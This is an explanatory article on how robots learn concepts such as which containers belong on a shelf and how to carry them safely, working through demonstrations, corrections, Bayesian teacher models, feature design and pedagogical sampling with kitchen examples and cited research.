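# How Robots Learn Concepts from Human Demonstrations and Judgements

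## What it means to teach a robot a concept

People teach robots in two broad ways, by showing them what to do and by reacting to what they have done. Research on both draws on robotics, machine learning and psychology. It is of practical use because a manufacturer cannot write down in advance what every household will want. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) gives the example of a system that ships to many people, each with their own preferences, and that will meet situations its designers did not foresee.

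Engineers have long specified tasks either by writing a score for the machine to maximise or by having an expert perform the task step by step. Both take training that most people lack. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the alternative, human guidance, to sports coaching. A coach usually cannot perform at the athlete's level, but the coach's comments still help the athlete improve.

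### A shelf, ten containers and a laptop

Consider a household robot with one arm on a wheeled base. Ten containers stand on the kitchen table, four of them mugs and the other six bowls, jars and a jug. The robot has to learn whether only the mugs belong on a shelf or all the containers do. It also has to learn to carry them upright, since they may be full, and to keep them away from a laptop that lies open on a desk along the way.

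A *concept* is a rule that sorts objects, situations or behaviours into those that fit and those that do not. The owner wants to convey the concept "belongs on the shelf", which sorts objects, and the concept "carried safely", which sorts movements. The robot can express these concepts only through *features*, which are properties it can measure, such as whether an object has a handle, how wide its opening is, how far it tilts from vertical and how far it is from the laptop.

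The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the usual notation, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, where the state covers everything relevant to the choice, such as the positions of the arm, the mug and the laptop. A *reward function* is a score over situations or actions that the robot tries to make as high as possible. For carrying, a simple one would be

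$$R = -w_1 \cdot \text{tilt} - w_2 \cdot \text{closeness to the laptop}$$

The positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each fault reduces the reward. If $w_1$ is far too large relative to $w_2$, the robot will keep the mug perfectly level but carry it straight over the keyboard. The robot maximises the total reward over the whole trip, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

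The same reward function can produce different policies in different kitchens. When the desk moves, the best route changes, but the criteria for choosing a route stay the same.

### Four signals from the teacher

A *demonstration* is an example of the behaviour the teacher wants, which she either performs herself or produces by moving the robot. The owner might take hold of the arm, with a mug in the gripper, and guide it around the desk to the shelf. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes the robot as passive throughout, receiving information about the entire movement. But this information doesn't show which parts of the movement mattered. She may have gone around the desk because of the laptop, because a chair stood in the way, or out of habit.

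With *evaluative feedback*, the teacher watches the robot and praises or criticises what it has just done, instead of steering it. If she says "bad" when the mug tips, the robot can learn that one action in one state was wrong, provided it links the word to the right moment. It does not learn which action would have been better.

The teacher might instead watch the robot carry a mug along two routes and pick the second. This is a *comparison*, a statement that one behaviour is better than another. Much of the literature calls it a preference. Comparisons are easy to give, but a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so a robot that relies on comparisons may need many of them.

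A *correction* is a change the teacher makes to the robot's behaviour, by hand, by remote control or through an interface. As the arm swings towards the laptop, the owner pushes it twenty centimetres aside. Her push shows where the movement went wrong and which way to change it. She leaves the rest of the movement alone, and the robot's designer has to decide whether that counts as approval.

### Bayes' rule

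All of these signals are evidence about something the robot cannot observe directly: what the owner wants. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for updating a belief on evidence. In words, a hypothesis becomes more probable to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. In symbols, for a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

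Here $P(h)$ is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. $P(d \mid h)$ is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, $P(h \mid d)$, is the *posterior*. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses, so the posteriors add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for "mugs only" and 0.5 for "all containers". The owner picks something that belongs on the shelf and puts it there. It is a mug. Under "mugs only" it had to be a mug, so the likelihood is 1. Under "all containers", if she picks at random among the ten, the likelihood is 0.4. Then

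$$P(\text{mugs only} \mid \text{mug}) = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.71$$

If she returns the mug to the table and picks again, a second mug raises the probability of "mugs only" to 0.86, and a third raises it to 0.94. A bowl would permanently rule out "mugs only", because a bowl has zero likelihood under that hypothesis and no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. But a teacher may sometimes pick up the wrong thing, so a careful designer assigns a small probability to such mistakes.

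The 0.4 depends on the assumption that the owner picks at random among the things that belong. Suppose instead that the robot picks up the mug and asks whether it belongs on the shelf, and she says yes. She would say yes under either rule, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. The robot should draw different conclusions in the two cases, even though a mug ends up on the shelf with her approval in both.

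What a robot learns from a teacher depends on its *teacher model*, which is its assumption about how the teacher's aims produce the signals she gives. Cederborg argues that every algorithm that learns from a teacher contains such a model, whether or not its designer wrote it down. Even a program that only imitates is built on the assumption that the teacher's actions are the ones she wants from the robot. He concedes that no teacher model will be fully accurate, but some are more accurate than others, and experiments with people can show which.

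### The teaching loop

Teaching rarely stops after one signal. The owner gives a demonstration or a judgement, the robot updates its policy, and the owner responds to the changed robot. *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (Booth, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how the owner also learns during this process. She first learns what the robot can and cannot do, then gives a response, and then has to learn what the updated robot does and compare it with the old one.

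On the first trip, say, the robot tilts the mug by thirty degrees but stays well clear of the desk. The owner says "bad". On the second trip it holds the mug level and passes ten centimetres from the laptop, and she says "bad" again. If the robot assumes she is judging the tilt both times, it will wrongly learn from the second trip that holding the mug level is bad. She might instead have said "good" on the second trip because the tilt had improved, and then the robot could conclude that the route was fine.

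This raises two questions about any method of learning from feedback. Can the method ignore who the teacher is, how the robot currently behaves and what the task is? And can a person who has merely watched the robot for a while judge it well? Booth and colleagues cite two findings that give early reasons to doubt that watching is enough. Bıyık and colleagues found that people could not state a preference when the change in the robot's behaviour was imperceptible or the options were about equally good. Sequeira and Gervasio found that users often anchor their view of a robot's abilities on the first things they see it do.

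### Copying an action and learning a concept

The most direct way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, in which the robot records the action the demonstrator took in each state and fits a policy that predicts those actions. It works well in some settings. Zhang and colleagues recount a 2016 project in which researchers mounted cameras on a hiker, labelled the images with the hiker's walking direction, and trained a small drone to fly down a forest trail. The known weakness is that errors compound, because a slightly wrong action takes the robot to a state that no demonstration covered, where its next action is likely to be worse.

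*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from the observed behaviour and then searches for a policy that scores well on it. Most such algorithms solve a full planning or learning problem at every round of inference, which takes a lot of computation. But the resulting policies are often more robust, because the robot practises in its surroundings during training and experiences the consequences of its own mistakes.

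If a robot is shown how to put a mug on a kitchen shelf and copies only the arm movement, it will release the mug in mid-air once someone moves the shelf. A robot that has learned to reproduce the effect will get the mug onto the moved shelf, but it may fail with a thermos flask. To have learned the concept, the robot must also handle the flask correctly, as well as a second shelf in another room.

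Inferring a demonstrator's goal does not guarantee that a robot learns what the person wants it to do. Cederborg gives an example where the learner should infer a goal and another where doing so can go wrong. In the first, a person throws a basketball at a hoop and mostly misses. A learner that defines success as matching the demonstrator should also miss, which is absurd, so it should infer the aim instead of copying the action. In the second, a person eats candy in front of the television, which predictably damages their teeth. A learner that mistakes this result for the aim might invent a better way of damaging teeth, when the person may not want it to do any of these things. Likewise, an owner who drinks from a mug on the way to the shelf is not showing the robot how to empty mugs.

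The choice of algorithm does not determine whether a robot has learned a concept. A policy cloned from enough varied examples may handle an unfamiliar mug well, while an inferred reward function may depend on handles when the owner cares about drinking vessels. A tester can find out whether the robot has learned the concept by changing the object, the room or the instruction.

Changing the instruction tests whether one of today's large robot policies has learned to follow it. Most of these policies are *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. A demonstration for such a model might contain 500 camera images, each with its own action, but only one instruction. According to *APT* (2026), this imbalance lets the part of the network that produces actions learn to predict them from the images alone. If every demonstration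 at the kitchen table involved a mug, the robot may reach for a mug even when the owner asks for the bowl. *LA4VLA* (2026) similarly argues that, with the standard training recipe, it is hard to tell whether a policy has learned a reusable link between instructions and actions or relies mostly on what the camera shows.

### From clickers to large robot policies

Teaching by reaction is older than robotics. In clicker training, a sound marks the exact moment an animal does the right thing, and food follows. According to behavioranalysishistory's *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners*, Keller and Marian Breland were the first to use clickers on dogs, and they used tin toy crickets. Around 2000, researchers applied the method to machines. Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000), in *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, built it into software for animated creatures, and Kaplan,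 Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, used it on an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. Kaplan's group thought it promising for unusual behaviours and sequences of actions, which a pet robot's owner might enjoy teaching.

Other researchers had a person give the rewards to a reinforcement learning program, which improves its policy by trial and error. This approach assumes that people give rewards the way the program expects. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this assumption experimentally by observing people teach a simulated robot. In her thesis of the same year, *Socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz argued that ordinary people would rely on their everyday social skills when teaching machines.

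The later shift towards large policies came from data. *RDGen* (2026) traces this shift from Google's RT-1 (2022), which showed that policies built on the transformer, the network design behind language models, benefit from large amounts of real robot data. Google's RT-2 (2023) added joint training with a vision-language model, so that knowledge about what things are could be used in control. OpenVLA and π0 followed in 2024. In March 2025 Nvidia introduced GR00T N1 for humanoid robots. The company's page *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* lists its training material as first-person video of people at work, real and simulated robot movements, and synthetic data.

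The systems of 2026 need much less teaching for each new task. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports Nvidia's results for GR00T 2, which the company presented in November. The model completed 40 of 50 evaluation tasks at least once without any demonstration of the task. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the five demonstrations came to under three minutes of robot data, and that Nvidia chose the 50 tasks from those on which the model had already passed 80% after five demonstrations. The 95% average therefore comes from favourable cases, and the selection probably exaggerates the gain from extra demonstrations too.

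Those three minutes required an enormous amount of human work. Infobae reports that the model was trained on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours of data from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of data from remotely controlled robots. Someone also has to notice the subtle errors that the researchers acknowledge the model sometimes misses, such as a screw that is only half turned.

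Guidance during the task also matters. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model, released in April, that recombines skills from different tasks. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed only part of the task after some false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and after several such sessions the company used the spoken instructions to train a higher-level policy that issued the steps by itself. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes the unguided attempt simply as a failure. The model's training data also includes the robot's own mediocre attempts, which are usable because they are labeled for quality and speed. Other teams have people intervene while the robot works and train the robot on those interventions.

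Large policies still depend on people for examples, for judgements of quality and for help with unfamiliar tasks. They also depend on people to make clear what a demonstration was meant to teach, which more data will not settle. Five demonstrations may be enough for such a robot to place mugs on a shelf reliably, but whether bowls belong there too depends on why the owner chose a mug all five times. Video from other people's kitchens can give the robot a sensible prior about her reasons, but the answer has to come from her.

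## Deciding what the robot must be able to represent

The robot's designer limits what the owner can teach it by choosing its features before the first demonstration. The robot can learn a concept only if those features take different values for cases that fit the concept and cases that do not.

The carrying reward in the previous section was a weighted sum of features, a form that much of the research uses. For a whole trip $\tau$ through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots$,

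$$R(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(\tau), \qquad \Phi_i(\tau) = \sum_t \phi_i(s_t)$$

Here $\phi_i(s_t)$ is the value of feature $i$ at moment $t$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Teaching changes the weights but not the list of features.

Suppose the robot measures the mug's tilt, its height above the table and the length of the route, but not its distance from the laptop. Two routes to the shelf are mirror images of each other. Route $a$ passes over the laptop and route $b$ over the empty half of the desk. All three features have the same totals on both routes, so for any weights

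$$R(a) - R(b) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(\Phi_i(a) - \Phi_i(b)\bigr) = 0$$

No matter how often the owner praised route $b$, the robot could not learn to prefer it. Replacing the sum with a neural network would not help, because a network also gives the same score to the same inputs. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, however flexible the function that combines them.

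### What the robot learns instead

Feedback about a missing feature still changes the weights the robot does have. Take a robot with only two features, average height in decimetres and route length in metres, which both count against a route:

$$R = -w_h \cdot \text{height} - w_l \cdot \text{length}$$

It starts with $w_h = 0$ and $w_l = 1$ and picks the route with the lowest penalty. A common rule for learning from a push compares the planned route with the route as pushed:

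$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha\,\bigl(\Phi_i(\text{pushed}) - \Phi_i(\text{planned})\bigr)$$

The rule raises the penalty on whatever the push reduced. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.5 here.

The robot sets off straight over the laptop, and the owner pushes the arm aside. Her hand also presses it down a little, so the pushed route has a height of 3 and a length of 2.3. The weights become $w_h = 0.5$ and $w_l = 0.85$. On the next trip the robot carries the mug over the laptop again, at half the height. She pushes the arm aside again, but this time she also lifts it, to a height of 3 and a length of 2.5. Now $w_h$ returns to 0, $w_l$ falls to 0.70, and the robot goes back to its original route.

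| Route | Height | Length | Penalty at the start | After one push | After two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 4 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 3.70 | 1.40 |
| Low over the laptop | 2 | 2.2 | 2.20 | 2.87 | 1.54 |
| Around the laptop | 4 | 2.4 | 2.40 | 4.04 | 1.68 |

She meant only to move the robot sideways, but the calculation includes that movement only as extra length. Each push lowers $w_l$, the weight on length, by 0.15. Five more pushes would make $w_l$ negative, and the robot would then prefer long routes in every room, with or without a laptop.

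*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows this happening on a real arm with seven joints. The robot could represent the cup's distance from the table but not its orientation. When a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, the standard rule changed the weight on table distance, and the movement began to oscillate.

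Demonstrations can mislead the robot too. Twelve people guided the same arm from a cupboard shelf down to a table while keeping a coffee cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot did not measure. From one starting position, some of their routes also happened to stay clear of a laptop. Given one of those routes, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

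### Detecting an inadequate set of features

Bayes' rule does not reveal the problem by itself, because the posteriors add up to 1 even when every hypothesis is wrong.

Bobu and colleagues therefore add a second unknown, $\beta$, to the teacher model. The robot assumes that a person with weights $w$ produces a route with probability

$$P(\tau \mid w, \beta) \propto e^{\beta R_w(\tau)}$$

With $\beta = 0$ she moves at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably she chooses routes with a high reward. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but in this method the robot infers it together with the weights. The robot holds the overall size of the weights constant, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ would give the same probabilities. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the robot concentrates its belief on those weights and a high $\beta$. If none does,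 it spreads its belief over all the weights at the lowest $\beta$, as it would if the person had been moving the arm aimlessly.

For a push, the robot compares the effort the person made with the least effort that would have changed its features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\bigl(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\bigr)}$$

Here $u$ is her push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on what the robot measures, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and $\lambda$ sets how much the robot assumes she minds the effort. The real method uses joint torques, but forces illustrate the idea. Suppose the robot measures only height, and she pushes with 20 newtons sideways and 5 down. Pushing 5 newtons straight down would have lowered the arm just as far, so the difference in the brackets is 425 − 25 = 400. If she had pushed only 1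 newton sideways and still 5 down, the difference would have been 1 and the robot's confidence would have been 400 times higher.

A robot with low confidence can stop and ask, discard the push, or learn less from it. Bobu and colleagues tested the last option in a user study with 12 participants. When people corrected something the robot could not represent, its behaviour was closer to what they wanted than under the standard rule, but there was no significant difference when it could represent the correction. Participants noticed less unintended learning but did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding them. This is about what one would expect, since the method reduces unintended learning without adding the missing feature.

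Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that a feature is missing. The routes that happened to avoid the laptop did not produce it, and it can occur when the robot has every feature it needs. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's feature favoured dropping it to table height at once. One such demonstration gave the robot no clear answer, even though it had the right feature. It needed all twelve demonstrations to identify that feature. A clumsy teacher can therefore look like a missing feature, and wrong assumptions about teachers in general can cause the same confusion. Adding features makes a missing one harder to detect, because some combination of them will fit almost any single push.

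### Learning from everything the robot senses

One remedy is to drop the chosen features and learn the reward directly from all the robot's measurements. The reward can then depend on anything the robot can sense. But far more rewards now fit the same demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to tell them apart.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with a neural network that used inverse reinforcement learning on a real arm's raw measurements, plus any features the robot already had. The network learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to weigh that against the other things that mattered.

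### Guiding the robot along a feature

The alternative in the same paper is to teach one feature at a time, with a *feature trace*. The owner places the gripper where the feature is strongest, say directly above the laptop, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She does not have to perform the task or put a number on anything. The robot assumes that the feature's value falls along the way and trains a network $\phi$ to rank the states:

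$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Training pushes this probability towards 1 whenever $s$ came earlier in the trace than $s'$. A second term in the training objective gives all starting points the same high value and all end points the same low value. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so even a few traces provide many training examples.

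An expert taught six features to the real robot arm. Distance from the table and distance from a laptop took four traces each. A more complicated feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, was only roughly right after ten traces.

Then twelve novices, all with a technical background, gave ten traces per feature by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. Most found it easy to think of traces, though several complained about the mouse.

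When the robot lacked just one feature, the novices' traces led to better rewards than inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, but when every feature came from novices, the advantage was no longer reliable. In both cases an expert supplied the feedback that set the weights. The novices were at a disadvantage because the pandemic kept them from using the real arm, but they also had help, because the experimenters told them which feature to teach. An owner who has just grabbed the arm must work out for herself what the robot is missing. For something as vague as comfort, she may not know where to start a trace.

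When its confidence estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then learns from the original push that it could not explain.

A trace can still be ambiguous. As the gripper moves away from the laptop, it also moves away from the edge of the table and from a cup beside the laptop. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while she edits a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the object she moved can explain why it became acceptable.

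The researchers tested four models on a scene with a cup beside the laptop. None of them identified the laptop as the relevant object when learning from traces of the arm. One model, whose designers had given it each object's position relative to the gripper, came close to the right answer when learning from traces of the laptop. With those same laptop traces, two more general models marked too wide an area as off limits, and the 2022 method did not connect the feature with the laptop at all. The researchers produced all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether owners would find it natural to teach the robot by moving objects.

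A trace can teach the robot to combine its existing inputs in a new way, but it cannot add an input. In a further test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The 2022 method also avoided the laptop with a closed cup, because none of its inputs indicate whether the cup is open. Two of the newer models, which receive "open" as an input, had close to zero error with the closed cup.

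### Answering questions about examples

For relations between objects, such as "near" or "upright", the owner can label examples by answering yes or no. But the robot's depth camera records objects as a *point cloud*, thousands of points in space, and a network that learns directly from point clouds needs thousands of labelled examples.

Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, get around this with a simulator, which provides every object's exact position, orientation and bounding box. A small network learns the concept from these few numbers and the person's answers. It then labels 80,000 simulated scenes. A larger network, the only one of the two that runs on the robot, learns from those labels to recognise the concept in point clouds.

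The method covered nine spatial concepts. For most of them, it classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly after 500 human answers, which would take an expert about ten minutes to give. Six concepts depend on the object's shape and orientation, such as whether a mug stands upright. On those six, a network trained on point clouds with only the human answers did no better than guessing.

How well the robot learns a concept depends on which questions it asks. In randomly generated scenes, most of the concepts were rare, with about eight positive examples for every hundred negative ones. The robot did better when it mixed random scenes with scenes it was unsure about and slight variations on the rarer kind of example. Asking three questions about each concept as a whole also sped up learning for all nine: whether it concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters,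 and whether size matters.

Another option is for the person to arrange the examples herself. When the teacher also answered the three general questions, accuracy levelled off after 200 to 300 arranged examples. But at the expert's pace, arranging that many takes 20 to 30 minutes, longer than answering 500 yes-or-no questions. All the answers in these experiments came from a simulated teacher. The robot still learned when 1 to 10% of them were randomly wrong, but real people's mistakes are unlikely to be random. For example, someone who is unsure where "near" ends will make most of her errors around that boundary.

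Sometimes the owner can't name the concept. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead show people three movements and ask which two are most alike. Suppose two pass over the laptop, one fast and one slow, and the third goes around it. If the owner pairs the two that pass over the laptop, the route evidently matters more to her than the speed. The robot builds its features from such judgements, then uses those features to learn different people's preferences on different tasks. Each answer is one of three choices, so it carries at most about 1.6 bits, and it doesn't show what made the two movements alike. But she doesn't have to say which movement is better, so her answers may also be useful for an owner with the opposite preference.

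### Writing a concept as a program

A robot could represent "put every mug on the shelf" as a score, but it could also store it as a short program: check each container on the table for a handle, and move it to the shelf if it has one. The same program works for any number of mugs, and an engineer can read it to find mistakes. Deleting the handle check changes the instruction to "put every container on the shelf".

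In *Beyond imitation* (2018), Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had robots learn concepts as "cognitive programs". They aimed for *zero-shot* transfer, in which the robot applies a concept to a new task without any examples of that task. But a program can only use the operations and checks available to it. If the robot cannot detect a handle, no arrangement of its other instructions will reliably pick out mugs.

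### Using language to select features

The owner could also say "stay away from the laptop". Some earlier systems had a language model write a reward function from the instruction. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to decide which measurements matter, then learns the reward function from demonstrations.

Their robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. It describes each state with 19 numbers. GPT-4o, a language model, reads the instruction and a description of the state and gives each number a mark $m_j$, 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises the reward function $r$ for reacting to an irrelevant one:

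$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_j (1 - m_j)\,\bigl|\,r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\,\bigr|$$

Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise in its $j$-th number. A simpler method sets the numbers marked irrelevant to zero, but a wrong mark then permanently removes information. This method performed poorly with the language model's marks. The softer penalty lets the demonstrations override some of the errors. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed, on average, 4.7 times as much data to perform as well as the penalty method.

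People also leave things out when they give instructions. If the owner says only "stay away", another language model, GPT-5, compares her demonstration with the shortest route and infers what she was avoiding. It recovered the full instruction 76.4% of the time. With the rewritten instructions, the share of marked numbers that mattered rose from 53% to 71%, but the share of important numbers that were marked fell from 91% to 88%. Failing to mark an important number is the more worrying mistake because it trains the robot to ignore something the owner cares about.

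Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The gap between the robot's chosen routes and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller with the language model's marks than with the simpler language method. Perfect marks made the gap 59.4% smaller, so the language model's errors eliminated about a quarter of the possible improvement.

All this assumes that the relevant measurement is among the 19. They cover the position and rotation of the gripper and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A language model can readily interpret "only when the mug is full", but the measurements don't include how full the mug is.

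### Choosing a method

When the robot already measures what matters and the owner can put it into words, language is the obvious place to start, because a sentence takes her a few seconds. She should still give a demonstration, since "away from the laptop" doesn't specify a distance.

Traces suit a quantity that rises or falls as the arm moves, especially when the robot lacks only one such quantity. Scene edits are worth the extra equipment when several objects stand close together. For relations between objects that a simulator can reproduce, yes-or-no answers are easy to collect, and the learned concept works on real camera data. Similarity judgements best suit a manufacturer who wants features that work for many owners. A program is a good choice when the concept involves steps or the word "every", if the robot can already carry out each check.

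There is much less evidence about human effort than about algorithms. The novices who gave traces were twelve technically trained people at a computer. A simulated teacher gave the yes-or-no answers, the researchers made the scene edits, and two experts gave the demonstrations for the language method. None of these results shows how long a typical owner would need to teach a feature, or how often she would teach the wrong one.

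In the kitchen, the laptop is the easier case because the robot can already locate it. A sentence with a demonstration or a few traces should be enough. Whether a mug is full is harder, because the robot first needs some way to measure how full it is, perhaps by weighing the mug when lifting it.

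## Inferring a concept from demonstrations

A robot that can tell mugs from bowls still has to work out what an example implies about the owner's rule. In the first kitchen example, that depended on who had chosen the mug and why.

### One mug, chosen in different ways

Suppose the room now holds eight containers, four of them mugs. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two rules, "mugs" and "containers". Then the demonstrator puts one mug on the shelf.

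Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, work out how a learner's conclusion should depend on the way someone chooses an example. They start from a distinction that they credit to Tenenbaum and Griffiths, among others. In *weak sampling*, someone picks an object without regard to the concept and only then says whether it fits. Each of the eight containers has a 1 in 8 chance of coming up, whichever rule is true, so

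$$P(\text{mugs} \mid \text{mug}) = \frac{\tfrac18 \times 0.5}{\tfrac18 \times 0.5 + \tfrac18 \times 0.5} = 0.50$$

In *strong sampling*, the owner draws at random from the things that belong. If her rule is "mugs", this particular mug had a 1 in 4 chance, and if it is "containers", a 1 in 8 chance. The equal priors cancel, which leaves

$$P(\text{mugs} \mid \text{mug}) = \frac{\tfrac14}{\tfrac14 + \tfrac18} \approx 0.67$$

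Psychologists call this advantage of the narrower concept the *size principle*.

Shafto and colleagues then add *pedagogical sampling*, in which a teacher picks an example for its effect on a learner. She favours an example $d$ according to how strongly it would make the learner believe the right concept $h$:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the teacher picks at random among the things that belong, which is strong sampling again. As $\alpha$ grows, she concentrates on the best examples. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout.

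Suppose she has a simple learner in mind, one that assumes strong sampling. After seeing a mug, it would give "mugs" a probability of 2/3 and "containers" 1/3. After seeing a bowl or a jar, it would be certain of "containers". If her rule is "mugs", the four mugs are equally good examples and she picks each with probability 1/4. If her rule is "containers", each mug has a weight of 1/3 and each of the other four containers a weight of 1. The weights add up to 16/3, so she picks any particular mug with probability 1/16. A robot that knows she chooses this way concludes

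$$P(\text{mugs} \mid \text{mug}) = \frac{\tfrac14}{\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16}} = 0.80$$

| How the owner or robot chose the mug | Chance of this mug under "mugs" | Chance under "containers" | Probability of "mugs" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the concept | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| At random from the things that belong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.67 |
| To help a simple learner | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.80 |

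The rise from 0.67 to 0.80 comes from the bowls and jars she left on the table. If she had meant all containers, she would probably have shown a bowl or a jar.

The 0.80 comes from one round of reasoning. The owner could also consider that the robot knows she is being helpful, and the robot could consider that in turn. Further rounds raise the figure to 0.86, then 0.89, and Shafto and colleagues continue until it stops changing. In the kitchen example it approaches 1, because a perfectly consistent teacher of "containers" would never show a mug. The result also depends on the learner the owner imagines. If she had imagined one that assumes weak sampling, the first round would have given 0.75.

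People draw different conclusions depending on how an example came about. Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a game about a hidden rectangle on a board. Some saw two labelled points and were told that a teacher had chosen them to be helpful. When both points lay inside the rectangle, these students tended to draw a rectangle with the points near its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves did not. People's behaviour only partly matches the theory, though. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently.

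Assuming that a teacher is being helpful can also mislead a learner. Shafto and colleagues recount an experiment by Topál's group in which an experimenter repeatedly hid a toy under one of two containers while calling 10-month-old infants by name and looking back and forth between them and the container. When the experimenter then hid the toy under the other container in plain view, infants tended to keep searching under the first. They made this mistake significantly less often when the experimenter had not given these social signals.

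The robot runs the same risk. Suppose the owner means all containers and picks one at random three times, putting it back each time. One time in eight, she will pick three mugs. A robot that assumes strong sampling will then give "mugs" a probability of 0.89, while one that assumes she chose each mug to be helpful will be more confident in this wrong answer, giving it 0.98.

### Interpreting a movement

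A demonstration of carrying is a series of choices about where to move next. To apply Bayes' rule, the robot needs the probability of each choice under every reward function it is considering. Inverse reinforcement learning usually gets this from a *noisily rational* demonstrator, who mostly takes good actions but sometimes takes a worse one. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, use the standard form:

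$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}$$

$Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward she would collect under the reward function $R$ if she took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted as well as possible. As in the previous section, $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. The probability of a whole demonstration $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and Bayes' rule turns that into a belief about the reward:

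$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(R) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

Suppose the arm can travel 2.0 metres straight over the laptop or 2.4 metres around it. One reward function counts only length, so $Q$ is −2.0 for the straight route and −2.4 for the detour. The other also subtracts 2 for passing over the laptop, which makes the values −4.0 and −2.4. The owner guides the arm around. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she does this is 0.40 if only length counts and 0.83 if the laptop matters too, so the probability that the laptop matters rises from 0.50 to 0.67. With $\beta = 5$ it rises to 0.89, because the robot assumes her choices are more deliberate and so infers more from the same detour. The robot compares only the reward functions on its list, though, and others could also explain the detour.

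This likelihood describes someone getting a job done. It doesn't allow for the possibility that she took the detour because the robot was watching.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho and colleagues model a demonstrator who wants to be understood by applying the pedagogical formula to movements:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(\tau \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid \tau)^{\alpha}$$

The observer on the right-hand side is the one from the previous formula, who assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. A demonstrator who is showing the task therefore favours the route from which this observer would most easily infer the reward.

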